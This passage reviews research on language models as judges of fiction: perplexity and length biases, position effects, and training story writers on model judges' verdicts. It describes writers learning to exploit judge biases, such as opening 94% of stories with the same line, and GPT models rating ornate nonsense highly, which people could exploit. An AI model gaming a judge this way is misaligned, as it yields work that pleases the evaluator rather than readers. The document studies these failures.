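*Perplexity Trap* (2025) examines search models that rank a machine's rewrite of a passage above the human original. The rewrite mostly keeps the meaning but has lower perplexity, and the paper attributes the higher ranking to that difference. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) repeated the comparison but measured perplexity with the search model itself. On scientific passages, the search model Contriever favored the lower-perplexity version in only 42.2% of pairs. Search models don't judge writing, but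 this result is a reason to measure perplexity with the judge itself rather than with another model.

With fiction, researchers could start by having several judges score the same stories. A story's wording and its readers' ratings are the same whichever model judges it, but its perplexity is not. The score that judge *j* gives story *i* could then be modeled as

score(i, j) = sᵢ + bⱼ + β × log perplexity(i, j) + error

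Here sᵢ is how well story i does with all judges, and bⱼ is how generous judge j is. If β is negative, judges score a story higher when they predict it better than other judges do.

Suppose β is −0.3 and human stories have four times the perplexity of machine stories. Predictability would then give machine stories an advantage of about 0.42 points (0.3 × ln 4). If judges favored machine stories by 0.60 points more than readers did, predictability could account for most of that difference. But text in a judge's own style is also easy for it to predict, so β would still combine the effect of predictability with any preference for that style.

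To separate the effect of predictability from the effects of style and quality, researchers would have to change a story's perplexity without changing its words. They could lightly train a copy of the judge to predict a random half of a set of unpublished stories, then have the copy and the original score the whole set. The training would make that half more predictable to the copy without changing the stories' style or readers' ratings. If the copy scored that half higher than the original did, but not the other half, predictability would be affecting its scores, although the copy might also be rewarding stories it recognized.

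A test of style would instead vary the mannerisms and hold predictability constant. Human editors could remove the mannerisms from some machine stories and add them to some human ones. Researchers would keep only the versions that readers rated as highly as the originals and that were equally predictable to the judge. A judge that still favored the versions with the mannerisms would be responding to machine style. If neither change affected the judge's scores, and those scores followed the readers' ratings, the simplest explanation would be that the judge and the readers preferred the same writing.

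Training changes both a model's style and which text it predicts easily, so testing judges of fiction at successive stages of training can provide some of this evidence.

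## Following two model families through training

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of open models through post-training to test whether it makes a model's writing more predictable and also teaches the model to prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Such a judge would not give higher scores to a model that learned to write more originally. Every version both wrote short stories and judged them. The writing became clearly more predictable, but the judges' preference for predictable stories barely changed.

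### Seven versions of two models

OLMo-2 and Zephyr are small models with about seven billion parameters, and their developers published a copy after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Zephyr, which is built on Mistral 7B, has only these three stages. OLMo-2 has a fourth, which rewards correct answers to tasks that a program can check.

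Each of the seven versions wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. One prompt asked for a very short story about the last phone call ever made. A limit of 220 tokens cut some stories off mid-sentence. After dropping 11 empty responses, the researchers had 1,389 stories.

The OLMo-2 versions judged only Zephyr stories, and the Zephyr versions judged only OLMo-2 stories. Because no judge read stories by its own family or by people, the experiment can't measure self-preference, family preference or a preference for machine-written text. It tests whether the judges prefer predictable text, a preference that could cause all three.

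### The writing became more predictable

Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each story a surprise score, which is the average negative log probability of its tokens. For a story of *n* tokens,

surprise = −(1/n) × the sum of log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

This is the logarithm of perplexity in nats, so a lower score means a more predictable story. A score of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4.

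The calculation has to include the prompt. In a first attempt without it, the one-word response "Silence" scored 6.2 nats, a perplexity of almost 500. Without a prompt to indicate the subject, a model predicts the first few words of any text poorly, and a short text has few later words to bring the average down.

To test whether the stories had become predictable to an outside model, the researchers had the base model of the other family score them:

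| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 nats | 2.105 nats |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower |
| Preference optimization | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.7% lower | no such stage |

Surprise is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity changed by more than these percentages suggest. It fell by about 16% for OLMo-2's stories and 41% for Zephyr's after supervised fine-tuning, and almost all of the change came at that stage.

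The researchers also tested whether training made each family's own writing more predictable to it. For each story, they subtracted its surprise under the family's base model from its surprise under the fully trained model. For OLMo-2, the difference was +0.434 for the base model's stories, −0.121 for stories written after fine-tuning and −0.567 for stories written after preference optimization. The trained model therefore predicted the base model's stories less well than the base model did, but predicted the fine-tuned stories better and the preference-optimized stories better by a wider margin. Zephyr's stories followed the same order, which held for all ten prompts in both families.

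The first and last stages exaggerate this trend because the model that wrote those stories was also one of the two that scored them, and a model can easily predict its own output. But the same decline appears in OLMo-2's two middle sets of stories, which neither scoring model wrote.

Part of the familiarity is a general chatbot style, since largely the same stories were familiar to the other family's trained model. Subtracting that model's familiarity scores left 0.692 nats of OLMo-2's total change of 1.015, and 0.261 of Zephyr's 0.569. Post-training therefore gave each family some habits that its own trained model could predict especially easily. The predictability explanation of family preference requires such habits, and it also requires judges to reward text that is predictable to them.

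### Getting a verdict from a base model

A base model may not follow an instruction to choose a story. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore gave it a prompt and two stories labeled A and B, ended the text with "The more creative response is Response", and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. In a second version, they replaced "creative" with "better".

They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a judge chose a story with probability 0.80 when it came first and 0.50 when it came second, the judge's preference for the story would be 0.65. The difference of 0.30 would measure the effect of position.

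A model that can't tell good writing from bad still produces probabilities. If the base models couldn't judge writing and the trained models could, training might seem to have created a bias when it had only created the ability to judge. Each judge therefore had to compare 60 stories with copies whose words had been shuffled, and it passed if it chose the real story at least 80% of the time.

Each judge then compared 200 pairs of intact stories. The researchers fitted this equation to its choices, where *p* is its preference for story *x* over story *y*:

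p = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative *b* means that the judge preferred the more predictable story. The last term controls for length, since a judge that liked long stories might otherwise appear to like whatever level of predictability they had.

### A small change in taste

Every judge passed the scrambled-story check when asked which story was better, so those results are the most trustworthy. These are the values of *b*:

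| Judge's stage | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| Preference optimization | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.069 | no such stage |

The stories in an average pair read by the OLMo-2 judges differed in surprise by 0.40 nats. At that difference, the base judge favored the more predictable story by 2.3 percentage points and the final judge by 2.8. Zephyr's estimates moved the other way, toward less predictable stories. When the researchers measured surprise with the judge's own base model instead of the writer's, Zephyr's final judge favored predictable stories by less than a point on an average pair.

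These estimates are uncertain because they come from only ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini repeatedly resampled the prompts to calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound on how much the preference for predictable stories could have grown. The bound was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs with the largest differences in surprise. The researchers acknowledge that it may be too low because there were so few prompts.

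The bound would be looser for comparisons between human and machine fiction. In Sui's comparison, professional writers' sentences were typically about 1.0 to 2.2 nats more surprising than a model's own, while the widest pairs here differed by less than 1 nat. If the largest bound, 0.069 per nat, held at those distances, training could have added 7 to 15 points to a judge's preference for the machine text. This is a linear extrapolation well beyond the data, but an effect that is small between two machine stories may not be small between a machine's story and a novelist's.

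The result is also limited because the surprise in this equation was measured only with base models, whereas the predictability explanation concerns text that the judge itself predicts well. A judge might favor a style that it learned to predict well during post-training, and a base model's scores would only partly reflect that.

Another problem is that each pair contained stories from two different training stages. Stories from later stages were more predictable, so a judge that liked them for their polish would also appear to like predictability. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the equation, the final OLMo-2 judge's *b* changed from −0.069 to +0.011. They therefore claim only that they did not detect the growth they had expected, and not that the judges like or dislike predictable writing.

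### "Creative" and "better"

Changing one word in the question affected the judges far more than any change in the stories' predictability. The table shows how often each judge chose the real story over its scrambled copy:

| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, preference optimization | 47% | 98% |
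| OLMo-2, reinforcement learning | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, preference optimization | 40% | 98% |

When asked which text was more creative, the fine-tuned Zephyr judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two possible answers, so it understood the format. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as "unusual", without requiring the text to make sense. The other trained judges mostly answered "A" regardless of which text came first, which explains why their results are close to 50%.

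The second question read "The more better response is Response" because the researchers had replaced one word without adjusting the grammar. They repeated the check with correct grammar on the two fine-tuned judges, and both passed. The wording with "creative" still failed when the question was put in the chat format used during training, so the problem was the word itself.

The judges behaved less strangely with real stories. When asked which story was more creative, the fine-tuned Zephyr judge preferred one about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its own prompt and broke off at "I wish". But it also preferred a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153". Even when asked which story was better, the judges chose the one that answered the prompt over one that answered a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

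Larger judges may not confuse creativity with strangeness. The three that scored the five-sentence stories gave almost the same marks for creativity as for effectiveness. A more explicit question might help smaller judges. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, used a prompt that put originality first but still required the response to be intelligible and to follow the brief. The judges' rankings of models still agreed only loosely with people's, with rank correlations from 0.04 to 0.60 depending on the judge and the task.

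### Length and position

Training also changed how strongly the judges responded to length. The table converts the researchers' estimates into the effect of doubling a story's length on its chance of winning, in percentage points, taking their logarithms as natural ones:

| Judges and question | Base judge | Final judge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, "more creative" | +0.3 | +7.5 |
| Zephyr, "more creative" | +8.4 | +14.0 |
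| OLMo-2, "better" | −4.8 | −11.0 |
| Zephyr, "better" | +4.9 | +12.1 |

The effect of length grew in all four rows, and by the end of training it was several times as large as the effect of predictability on an average pair. But OLMo-2's final judge favored longer stories when judging which was more creative and shorter ones when judging which was better. The token limit may partly explain the preference for shorter stories, since it cut off the longest ones and a judge could reasonably mark down a story without an ending.

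A preference for longer stories isn't always a mistake. When Fein and colleagues paired Reddit stories by their votes, the longer story was more popular in 65.25% of pairs. They removed pairs until length stopped predicting the winner. A reward model they trained without this correction chose the longer story in most cases, so it had turned readers' tendency into a rough shortcut.

Sentence length can also matter. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which works through a task in writing before it answers, and the other came from a model without that training. Seven student readers gave the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of their votes, while a judge made up of Llama and Qwen models preferred them in 98.3% of pairs. For DeepSeek's models, the judge chose the reasoning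 model's story in 95% of pairs, although readers gave those stories only 42.9% of their votes. The judge's preference partly followed sentence length.

In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, the order of the stories also mattered more after training. When judges were asked which story was more creative, swapping the two changed the base judges' probabilities by an average of 0.15 in each family. For the final judges, the average change was 0.37 in OLMo-2 and 0.21 in Zephyr.

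Some of that may come from reading the verdict off a single token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared this method with letting small judges write out an answer first. On 924 pairs where a Qwen3 judge would not have started its answer with a verdict, forcing an immediate choice produced verdicts that changed with the order 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write. The forced choice almost always went to whichever answer came first, much as OLMo-2's trained judges kept answering "A". The method had little effect on accuracy in most of the paper's tests, so it distorts measurements of position bias more than the quality of the verdicts.

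Current large judges are much less influenced by the order of the answers than earlier judges were, at least on general questions. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts, beyond those that changed when the researchers repeated the question without swapping. For two judges from 2024, the figures were 37 and 21. The newer judges also penalized padding, which GPT-3.5 had rewarded.

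However, Lukassen and colleagues tested eight specialized judges that return a probability without writing anything, and all eight had a position bias. Two of them were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed almost no position bias when it could explain its verdict. The specialized judges were also trained differently, so the lack of an explanation may not be the cause.

### Less predictable stories that fell apart

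To separate predictability from training stage, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of stories, both written by the final Zephyr model, that differed in predictability but not in quality. They tried three methods, and both rated a sample of the results for coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which story was which. They had decided in advance that every story meant to be less predictable must score at least 3, with a median of at least 4.

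| Method | Average increase in surprise | Scores of stories meant to be less predictable | Scores of their partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an improbable story | −0.031 | not rated | not rated |
| Raising the temperature | 0.768 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Selecting from ordinary stories | 0.176 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking the model did not work. It wrote about apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms, which may just be what a language model predicts for a dramatic story.

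Temperature controls how often a model picks improbable tokens. If a model gives two possible words probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increases the second to about 16%. Raising the temperature made the stories much less predictable, but also less coherent. In one story, a map shows a river, but according to the next line the river has not existed for centuries and is missing from the map.

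The evidence from the selected stories is weaker. Their scores average 2.9, against 3.1 for their more predictable partners, and the partners would also have failed the quality rule. The researchers chose to rate the pairs with the widest gaps, where any loss of quality should be easiest to see. Zephyr may write too poorly for this test.

Across both methods, the raters thought the more predictable story was better in six of eight pairs. A judge that made the same choices might be correctly rejecting incoherence. The Reddit stories have the same problem, since both readers and the judge gave lower scores to less predictable human writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini never ran a judge on their new pairs, because they could not have interpreted its choices.

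Larger experiments support the link between high temperature and incoherence. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, had 36 people rate stories that Llama 2 wrote at seven temperatures. Higher temperatures were weakly associated with novelty and moderately associated with incoherence.

Human writers seem better able to be unpredictable and still make sense. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, 26 professional writers made 8,618 judgments of expressions in *New Yorker* fiction and in machine-written passages. Expressions with rarer wording were less likely to fit their context in text by two OLMo models, but rarity made no difference in the human text. The writers considered only about 9% of the rarest quarter of expressions creative. One expression that did not fit its context was GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed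 the chairs".

Model judges may reject unpredictable text without noticing such faults. On a measure that penalizes both false alarms and omissions, GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 at finding the expressions that the writers considered novel, but only about 14 at finding those that did not fit. Surprise scores don't locate the faults either. Nik Khah and Bahreini marked seven contradictory sentences in three broken stories, and only one was among the most surprising quarter of sentences in its story.

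## Training a writer on a model judge's verdicts

Developers can train a model to write fiction by having a model judge score its drafts, then adjusting the model to make writing like the high-scoring drafts more likely. A biased judge can therefore teach the model to write whatever the bias rewards. But some biases have no effect on this kind of training, and a judge's preference for machine-written text can be one of them.

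### The training loop

The model in training, here called the writer, receives a prompt and writes several drafts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A judge scores the drafts or compares them in pairs. The training software then updates the writer to make the drafts the judge favored more probable and the others less probable, and the process repeats.

In self-rewarding training, the judge is the writer itself or a copy of it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Yuan and colleagues with proposing the method in 2024. If the judge changes along with the writer, the judge's preferences can drift from one round to the next.

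The software can turn the verdicts into preferences, each with a preferred draft y⁺ and a rejected draft y⁻. Direct preference optimization then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π(y) is the probability the writer gives to draft y, π₀(y) is the probability a frozen earlier copy gives to it, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred draft becomes more probable under the writer than under the frozen copy, and the rejected draft less probable. A smaller β lets the writer move further from the frozen copy.

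Alternatively, the software can compare each draft with the others written for the same prompt:

relative reward = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes drafts with positive rewards more probable and drafts with negative rewards less probable. Both methods depend only on the differences between drafts.

### Which biases reach the writer

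In an invented example, a judge's score is the sum of a draft's quality, a bonus for a particular style, and a constant that all machine text receives. The writer produces four drafts. The table leaves out the constant for now, and its last column gives the relative rewards from a judge that scores only quality.

| Draft | Quality | Style bonus | Score | Relative reward | Reward for quality alone |
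|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | −1 | +1.41 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 | +1 | −1.41 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 8 | +1 | 0 |

With the style bonus, C, the worst draft, ties with D for the highest score, and B, the best draft, ties with A for the lowest. Training on these scores makes C more probable and B less probable, the opposite of what would happen with an unbiased judge. The drafts that become more probable have an average quality of 5.5, compared with 6.5 for those that become less probable.

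Now suppose the judge adds 2 to the score of every machine text. The scores become 9, 9, 10 and 10, but their average also rises by 2, so the relative rewards stay the same. Self-preference and family preference cancel in the same way if they add the same amount to every draft. They don't cancel if the judge adds more to the drafts most typical of its own model, because that acts as a style bonus.

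The constant matters when the judge compares machine writing with human writing. Even with no style bonus, a constant of 2 gives a machine draft of quality 7 a score of 9, while a human story of quality 8 scores 8. This would distort a ranking, and also training if developers mixed human stories in with the drafts or stopped training once the drafts started to beat human stories.

Adding a constant to every score can also erase the differences between drafts if the scale has a maximum. With a constant of 3 and a scale that ends at 10, all four drafts would score 10 and the writer would learn nothing. Llama 3.3 similarly gave all 100 machine stories a perfect score on six qualities.

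A judge's average preference for machine text is therefore a poor guide to how well it would train a writer. Even a judge that greatly overrates machine text could train a good writer if it ranked that writer's drafts correctly, and one with no average preference could still reward mannerisms and train a bad writer.

### Reddit votes, copied twice

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a large experiment that tested judges as trainers of fiction writers. Its central question was whether the most accurate judge is also the best trainer. The judges and writers were all models from one family, Qwen3.

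The researchers first trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from LitBench to pick the story with more Reddit votes. This reference judge agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. The researchers then used it to label about 22,000 more pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices.

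The researchers trained the writers, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the smaller judges' verdicts. Each writer produced two stories per prompt, and its judge compared them in both orders. The researchers discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out and used the rest for direct preference optimization. Every ten training steps, they collected new stories, and the reference judge compared these with stories from other stages and other writers.

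Raychev and colleagues turned these comparisons into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a writer 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

Training the judge helped. A 4-billion-parameter writer's rating peaked at 961 with a trained answer-only judge of the same size and at 476 with an untrained one. The untrained judge was in effect a copy of the writer before training, so that pairing was the closest the experiment came to self-rewarding training. A larger judge also helped. In a separate set of ratings, a writer of the same size peaked at 1,488 with a trained judge of 4 billion parameters and at 1,719 with a trained judge of 14 billion.

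### The more accurate judges were worse trainers

The researchers compared two kinds of judge. Answer-only judges gave their verdict immediately and learned by imitating correct verdicts. Reasoning judges wrote out an analysis first and learned through GRPO, which rewarded them when their verdict was correct. On fixed pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often at every size.

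As trainers, they usually did worse. The table shows how far the peak rating of a writer trained by an answer-only judge exceeded that of a writer trained by a reasoning judge of the same size:

| Writer's parameters | Judge's parameters | Lead with answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
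| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and five of the intervals exclude zero. The average lead was 126 points, or about 67% of comparisons won. The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the comparisons, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

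A similar reversal appeared within a single judge's training. Over 50 steps, a reasoning judge's agreement with the reference judge rose from 79.2% to 82.3% of pairs, but the earlier version trained the better writer.

Accuracy on human stories may be a poor guide because the writer's drafts soon stop resembling the stories the judge learned from. The judge's mistakes on those new drafts then determine what the writer learns. The ratings fit this explanation. By the end of training, writers trained by reasoning judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for the others. With a reasoning judge, the largest writer peaked after about 130 of roughly 460 steps. Raychev and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis. They also can't say whether the reasoning itself caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge learned by different methods.

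No human reader checked the gains either. The reference judge was trained only on human stories, so its verdicts on machine stories may be unreliable too. It was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may have had the same preferences as the answer-only judges that performed better. The researchers had a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from two of the settings. It preferred the writers trained on the answer-only judges' verdicts in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%), which neither confirms nor refutes the result.

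### The same opening line 94% of the time

A writer could earn high ratings with repetitive stories. When the writer and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained on the answer-only judge's verdicts began 94% of its stories with the same line when its rating peaked. Its stories also repeated more lines than those of the writer trained on the reasoning judge's verdicts.

The loop makes this kind of repetition easy to learn and hard to unlearn. Suppose a judge slightly prefers one opening line. At first, drafts with that line beat drafts without it, so the line spreads. Once both drafts in nearly every pair have it, the line no longer affects which draft wins, just as the constant canceled in the invented example, so nothing in the training pushes the writer to drop it.

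A judge given only two stories at a time can't determine how common the line is, as with the stock phrases in the five-sentence stories. Developers could detect the repetition without a judge by counting phrases that recur in stories from many prompts, and subtract a penalty for them from the reward.

### Greetings that human experts checked

Human experts did assess the results of a smaller experiment. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or buying a new car.

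To improve the judge, one model competed against it by writing bad greetings that were hard to distinguish from good ones. The judge labeled each greeting good or bad. When it made a mistake, another component analyzed the error and suggested improvements to the judge's instructions. The judge's labels, 1 for good and 0 for bad, then became the rewards for training the writer with GRPO.

The table gives the percentage of greetings that the judge and the human experts rated as excellent:

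| Model | Common occasions, judge | Common occasions, experts | Other occasions, judge | Other occasions, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 56.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| Trained on example greetings | 92.6 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| Trained by the judge | 96.6 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | 94.2 | 93.0 | 83.8 | 85.6 |

The judge's figures rose only slightly more than the experts' did, whereas they would have risen much more if the writer had learned to please the judge at the experts' expense. For common occasions, the experts' figure rose by 37.4 points, and the judge's figure went from 1.6 points below it before training to 1.6 points above it afterward. Most of the experts' gain didn't require a judge, since training on example greetings alone brought their figure to 90.0%.

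Wei and colleagues tested the judge on 2,000 greetings, half of them popular with users and half unpopular, as measured by clicks and copying. It accepted 97.7% of the popular greetings and, based on its published precision, about 27% of the unpopular ones. A lenient judge can apparently still be useful if many of the writer's early drafts are bad enough for it to reject.

Greetings are a much easier case than stories because they are short and conventional, and a stock phrase that would spoil a story may suit a New Year's greeting. A rating of excellent or not excellent also can't show whether the greetings became more alike.

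### A story writer that annotators preferred

*Rewarding Creativity*, a January 2026 paper from Alibaba, provides the best evidence that a model judge can improve longer fiction. The writer in the study, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, continued stories from an outline, character profiles and a summary of the plot so far.

The judge was a reward model that wrote an analysis before giving its verdict. It was trained on more than 4,000 pairs of stories labeled by screenwriters, and on further pairs where several leading models agreed on the better story whichever one came first. On 500 new pairs, it agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which had special training. A reward model of the same size that only output a score agreed with them 54.1% of the time.

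Human annotators then compared stories for 300 new prompts:

| Opponent | Trained writer preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before judge training | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A version trained with the score-only reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The comparison with the earlier version best isolates the effect of the judge. The result against Gemini also reflects the writer's training, before the judge was involved, on a large body of story-related text and on extracts from published novels. The score-only version also lacked the full system's improved weighting of rewards. When the researchers added it, annotators still preferred the full system 62.7% of the time.

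The annotators compared the trained writer's stories only with machine-written ones, so their choices don't show whether the stories matched published fiction. Some training pairs were selected because models agreed on them. If those models all like the same mannerism, this filter keeps pairs in which the story with the mannerism wins, and the reward model learns to reward it. Screenwriters labeled some pairs, which could counteract this, but only where they disagreed with the models.

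### When self-rewarding works in theory

Fu and colleagues provide a mathematical account of full self-rewarding training, in which the model serves as both writer and judge in every round. Their judge doesn't write a verdict. The reward for a draft is the logarithm of the probability that the writer gave it:

reward(y) = log π(y)

This judge scores stories only on predictability. Suppose that a writer can produce three stories for a prompt, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If β is 1, one ideal update squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 66%, 24% and 11% after rounding. A second update gives 87%, 11% and 2%, and a third raises the first story's probability to 98%. The calculation doesn't include quality, so the most probable story becomes more probable even if it is the dullest.

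The theorem says when a real training process, with a limited number of samples, will get close to this outcome. It has several conditions:

- The set of models that training can reach must include the best possible result of the update.
- β must be small, at most about 1/√n, where *n* is the number of samples per round.
- For every prompt and in every round, the model must give its most probable answer at least some minimum probability *c*.
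- That answer must also stay ahead of the next most probable one by at least a fixed margin γ, measured as a difference in log probability.

After *T* rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is then, with high probability, at most about

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability that the starting model gives its top answer, so κ is large when those probabilities are low. The term with κ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so further training can make up for low starting probabilities. A single round may not be enough, because Fu and colleagues also prove that any method can fail often in one round if κ is about as large as *n*.

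These conditions are hard to meet with whole stories, so the theorem is better suited to short answers. Suppose the most probable token never has a probability above 0.9, and a story has 300 tokens. The most probable story then has a probability of at most 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. *c* must also cover the starting model, so it can't be larger than that. Ignoring γ and δ, the limit would be meaningless unless each round had more than about 50 trillion samples.

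Fu and colleagues also define success as giving one answer nearly all the probability, which is wrong for fiction. That goal is useful when a question has one right answer, but a model that wrote fiction this way would tell the same story nearly every time it received the same prompt. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to match any outside preference. They prove a result about a model's confidence in its own answers and include no stories for readers to check.

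Self-rewarding systems that use written verdicts may behave differently, since a judge can criticize a story that it finds easy to predict. The theory applies to these systems only to the extent that their verdicts favor predictable stories, and the evidence for that in fiction is weak.

### GPT's high marks for nonsense

Tests of OpenAI's models show what a style bonus might look like in a commercial system. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes experiments by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, with bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked GPT models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

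The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. One that GPT rated highly included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig found that models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated nonsense higher than plainer text, even when they reasoned before answering. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower their rating of it.

Heilig infers that a taste like this could pass from one model version to the next, because AI companies increasingly use models to judge one another's work during development. The taste's persistence from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 fits that idea, but tests of finished models can't show how OpenAI trained them. Each version could have picked up the taste separately, from similar training text or from human raters who liked ornate prose. The lay readers of the five-sentence stories, for instance, called the machine stories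 wordy but still gave them high marks for creativity.

After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he also noticed that GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the model to recognize them. If so, its ratings of those phrases no longer reflect its general taste, and a fair test would need new phrases.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, agreed that nonsense can disrupt an AI's judgment, but he was not convinced that people are very different. He expects almost any form of reasoning to have biases and blind spots. He was mainly concerned that people could exploit this weakness where there is little human oversight, for example at academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

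Researchers could test Shevlin's objection by asking readers to rate the same sentences blind. The Star mentions no human ratings. If lay readers also preferred the nonsense, GPT would share a human weakness, but it could still train a writer badly.

Other judges may be less likely to reward rare words in broken sentences. In Moëll's experiments with damaged literary passages, removing the author's voice lowered the score by about 2.3 points. Damaging the structure lowered it more, and simplifying the vocabulary lowered it far less. However, the passages were famous, and the models were not the ones Heilig tested.

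To find out whether training on model judges' verdicts causes a preference for nonsense, researchers would need versions of one model from before and after that training. Heilig's explanation would have strong support if the later version preferred nonsense but the earlier version and one trained on human verdicts did not.

### Training judges on readers' choices

A common remedy is to train the judge on human preferences. Fein and colleagues did this with 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit, and their best reward models agreed with Reddit users' votes on 78% of new pairs, five percentage points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these models had only a billion parameters, so they would be much cheaper to use in training than a large commercial judge.

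Data quality mattered more than quantity. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so the researchers used a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. Without that rule, a small reward model stopped improving at about 65% accuracy, even with more than nine times as many pairs. When they kept the rule but did not correct for length, the model stopped improving at about 70%.

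The advantage shrank when the reward model judged machine stories, as it would have to in training. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then took the stories the reward model rated highest and lowest for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 people compared each pair, choosing the higher-rated story 57% of the time and the lower-rated one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

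The 57% and the 78% are not directly comparable, because one reader's choice is harder to predict than a total of many votes. Still, the best and worst of 64 stories should have been easy to tell apart if the reward model had measured what these readers valued. A writer trained on this judge's verdicts might improve, but much of what it learned would not matter to readers.

Votes also have biases. Reddit users tend to be male, educated and middle-aged, and people sometimes vote for social reasons. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. A writer trained on such votes might learn to end every story with a twist, which would be tiresome.

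A reward model that does well on Reddit stories may do much worse on other kinds of writing, such as scripts or poems. On WritingPreferenceBench, the collection of text pairs from *Beyond Correctness*, existing reward models were right only about 58% of the time.

We also can't tell from a judge's accuracy whether its mistakes are random. If a judge is right 58% of the time and its errors are unrelated to one another, they partly cancel over thousands of pairs, and the writer should slowly improve. If the judge's errors come from favoring drafts with a certain mannerism, every such error trains the writer to use it. A mixed panel of judges can reduce random errors, but not a stylistic bias that all its members share.

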